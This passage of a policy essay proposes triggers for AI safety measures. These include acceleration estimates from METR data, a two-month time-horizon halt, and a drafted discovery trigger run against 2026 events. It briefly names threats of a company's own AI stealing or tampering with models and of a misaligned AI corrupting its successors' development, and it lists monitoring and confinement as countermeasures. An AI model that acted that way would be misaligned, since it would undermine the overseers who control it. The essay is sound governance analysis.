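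METR's figures allow a rough replay of the first sign. METR estimated that Anthropic's overall progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. If computing power and software normally contribute equally, and only software sped up, then software progress was 2.8 times as fast, since the average of 1 and 2.8 is 1.9. The 18 months before 1 August 2026 contained eight months at the old pace and ten at the new one:

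8 × 1 + 10 × 2.8 = 36 months of progress

On these assumptions, the first sign appeared around 1 August, 101 days before Anthropic's determination. According to Zinner, Anthropic also described its models that month as "a key factor" in the faster trends continuing, so the condition about AI's role would have been met too. In the six-month version, the condition about pace would have been met in January, but the condition about AI's role probably would not.

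The estimate is fragile. The date moves to April 2027 at the low end of METR's 95% interval (1.5 times) and to March 2026 at the high end (2.8 times). The baselines also differ, since Davidson compares progress with 2020–23 and METR with March 2024 to October 2025.

The protective measures are demanding. Davidson gives priority to three:

- Security that could stop a well-resourced state, or the company's own best AI systems, from stealing or tampering with models.
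- Training, confinement and monitoring good enough to ensure that a misaligned AI is not corrupting the development of its successors.
- An outside organisation that must approve high-stakes decisions, including any decision to improve AI abilities rapidly.

Less urgent measures include a declared limit on the speed of development, which the company could exceed to avoid falling behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor.

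### Halting at a fixed time horizon

The forum proposal to halt development once METR's time horizon passes two months is simpler than Davidson's because it doesn't require estimating what caused an acceleration. In May 2026, its author hoped this threshold left about two years to prepare.

The trend since then suggests it would take less time. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, which is slightly more than three doublings from 40 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach tasks of that length in the second half of 2027. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) supports extrapolating at this end of the scale. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take people two to 30 minutes are all about equally difficult for AI, but that above this range difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

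But METR may be unable to tell when a model's time horizon passes two months. A contributor to the online discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* thought that evaluators might soon recognise a tenfold boost to researchers but not a horizon above 200 hours. A halt at 350 hours would then rest on an extrapolation, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would dispute it.

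A two-month horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two months, as METR (2026) explained in January. Real work seems to be much harder for AI than the test tasks. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam analyzed internal data that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published. In that analysis, the horizon on real tasks at an 80% success rate was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolating from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times higher. If that gap persists, the halt could come well before any model can do two months of ordinary research.

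### Discoveries as warning signs

A remark about the Riemann hypothesis came close to being a discovery trigger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis Has (Likely) Fallen?*, recalls that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American in May 2026 that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. Bauschard values the remark because Sutherland made it in advance, whereas people often choose a test of AI after a system has passed it. But Sutherland did not say what anyone should do if an AI proved the hypothesis, or whether a proof by a mathematician and an AI together would count.

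OpenAI's document for regulators attaches consequences to its risk tiers, but not to the discoveries it lists as examples of those tiers.

### A draft trigger

The clauses below illustrate how a company could write a discovery trigger for the AI research threshold. The numbers are placeholders.

1. **Problems.** A panel independent of the company keeps a confidential list of 60 open problems, at least half of them in machine learning. It counts problems that one insight could settle as a single problem, marks any whose solution would be a breakthrough, and replaces each one that somebody solves.
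2. **Attempts.** Within 14 days of first using a new model internally, the company runs it three times on every problem, with a budget and software that the panel approves. It reports all results, including failures.
3. **Log.** The company keeps the full record of these runs and of any other work on a listed problem, including prompts, human suggestions, computing cost and relevant training data.
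4. **Provisional stage.** This begins two working days after a model has solved three problems, or one marked as a breakthrough, and a proof assistant or a repeated experiment has confirmed the results. Solutions from outside the required runs count.
5. **Attribution review.** Three outside specialists have 30 days to read the log, search the literature and order reruns without human hints. They exclude any solution whose decisive idea came from a person or an earlier publication.
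6. **Full stage.** This begins if enough solutions survive the review. A solution that the reviewers cannot settle in time counts as the model's own.
7. **Ruling out.** The company may not cite a lack of discoveries as evidence that a model is below the threshold. It must use benchmarks of prerequisite tasks for that.

Requiring three solutions protects against luck. Suppose a model below the threshold has a 1% chance of solving each problem, a model above it has a 10% chance, and the outcomes are independent. A rule requiring one solution would fire for the weaker model 45% of the time. Requiring three would reduce that to 2%, and the rule would still fire for the stronger model 95% of the time. If the weaker model's chance were 3%, however, the false-alarm rate would be 27%, so the panel would have to raise the required number of solutions as models improved.

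Machine-learning problems would be harder to write than mathematical ones. Some could require a measurable gain, such as reaching a given score with a tenth of the usual computation. Others would need human judges. In one of METR's new tasks, models had to design an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough, although Opus 5.5 came close. A panel could include such tasks, but the verdicts would be slower and easier to dispute.

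### Running Navier–Stokes through the draft

If the draft had been in force at OpenAI in September 2026 and the panel had marked the Navier–Stokes problem as a breakthrough, the provisional stage would have begun on about 10 September, but only because the draft counts solutions from outside the required runs. OpenAI's new model had been in training only since late August, and the company set it to work on the problem on 1 September, well within 14 days. But the required runs would almost certainly have failed. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI's successful effort used about 130 billion tokens of output, far more than any panel could demand for 60 problems.

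The attribution review would then have had to address the dispute over whether the model had learned from the drafts that Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge put into OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use had helped improve its models. The specialists could search the training data, but de-identified data is designed to be hard to trace, and a rerun would use the same trained model. Their 30 days would probably have ended without an answer, and the full stage would have begun by default around 10 October.

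The draft trigger would therefore have fired, but on a solution whose origin was still unsettled. Reversing the default would let a company avoid the trigger by keeping poor records. The breakthrough route also weakens the link to the threshold, because one theorem about fluids would have set off a trigger meant for automated AI research. Without that route, the most famous AI discovery of the year would not have set off the trigger until two more followed.

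The Riemann proof shows that a panel dealing with listed companies would need rules on share trading as well as expertise in mathematics. Under the draft, Anthropic would have had to tell the panel about the proof by 17 November, two days before its shares began trading, so panel members would have known something that investors did not.

### What should follow when it fires?

If a trigger requires too much of companies, they will be reluctant to adopt it or to look for discoveries. Anthropic says in its policy that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure" thresholds to the one for AI research, with less demanding versions of the same safeguards. A discovery trigger could be one of these, with requirements that increase as the evidence gets stronger.

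| Evidence | What the company does | When it may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional stage | Gives outside evaluators access, repeats its tests with more computing power, and holds back wider use of the model | The review excludes too many solutions |
| Full stage | Publishes a risk analysis within 30 days, has outsiders review it, and starts building the next level of security | An outside reviewer accepts a case that the model is below the threshold |
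| Full stage, and signs of faster AI progress or of a model replacing researchers | Stops training more capable models | Outside reviewers confirm that the protections are in place |

The review is the easiest consequence to justify, because it takes few resources and produces better evidence. Anthropic already promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than those it has analysed before.

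Stronger security takes longer to build. For its AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with level 4 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. If building it took a year, even the earliest 2026 trigger in the table, the Erdős problem, would have come too late, only 308 days before Anthropic's determination. A company should begin this work at the full stage, without waiting for proof that it has crossed the threshold. Starting too early is rarely a waste, since the company will need the security for later models anyway.

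A pause is much harder to justify on a discovery alone. In the earlier invented example, solving an open problem raised the chance that a model was over the threshold from 10% to 25%. At 25%, a pause is worthwhile only if failing to pause for a dangerous model would do more than three times as much harm as pausing for a safe one. Some people would readily accept that, given what could go wrong, but the companies have not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's prospectus to mean that it will not slow down on its own and that its business will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve AI systems that improve AI. If a company risked falling behind a less cautious rival, Davidson would let it relax two of the less urgent measures, the speed limit and a commitment to use its AI systems more for alignment research than for improving abilities. The note makes no such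 exception for the pause.

Requiring a second kind of evidence makes a needless pause less likely but takes time. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz calculates from a naive extrapolation that full self-improvement may be less than a year away. If that is right, a 30-day review followed by 30 days of measuring acceleration would take at least a sixth of the remaining time. A company could shorten the delay by measuring acceleration continuously, so that the second kind of evidence is ready when the first arrives.
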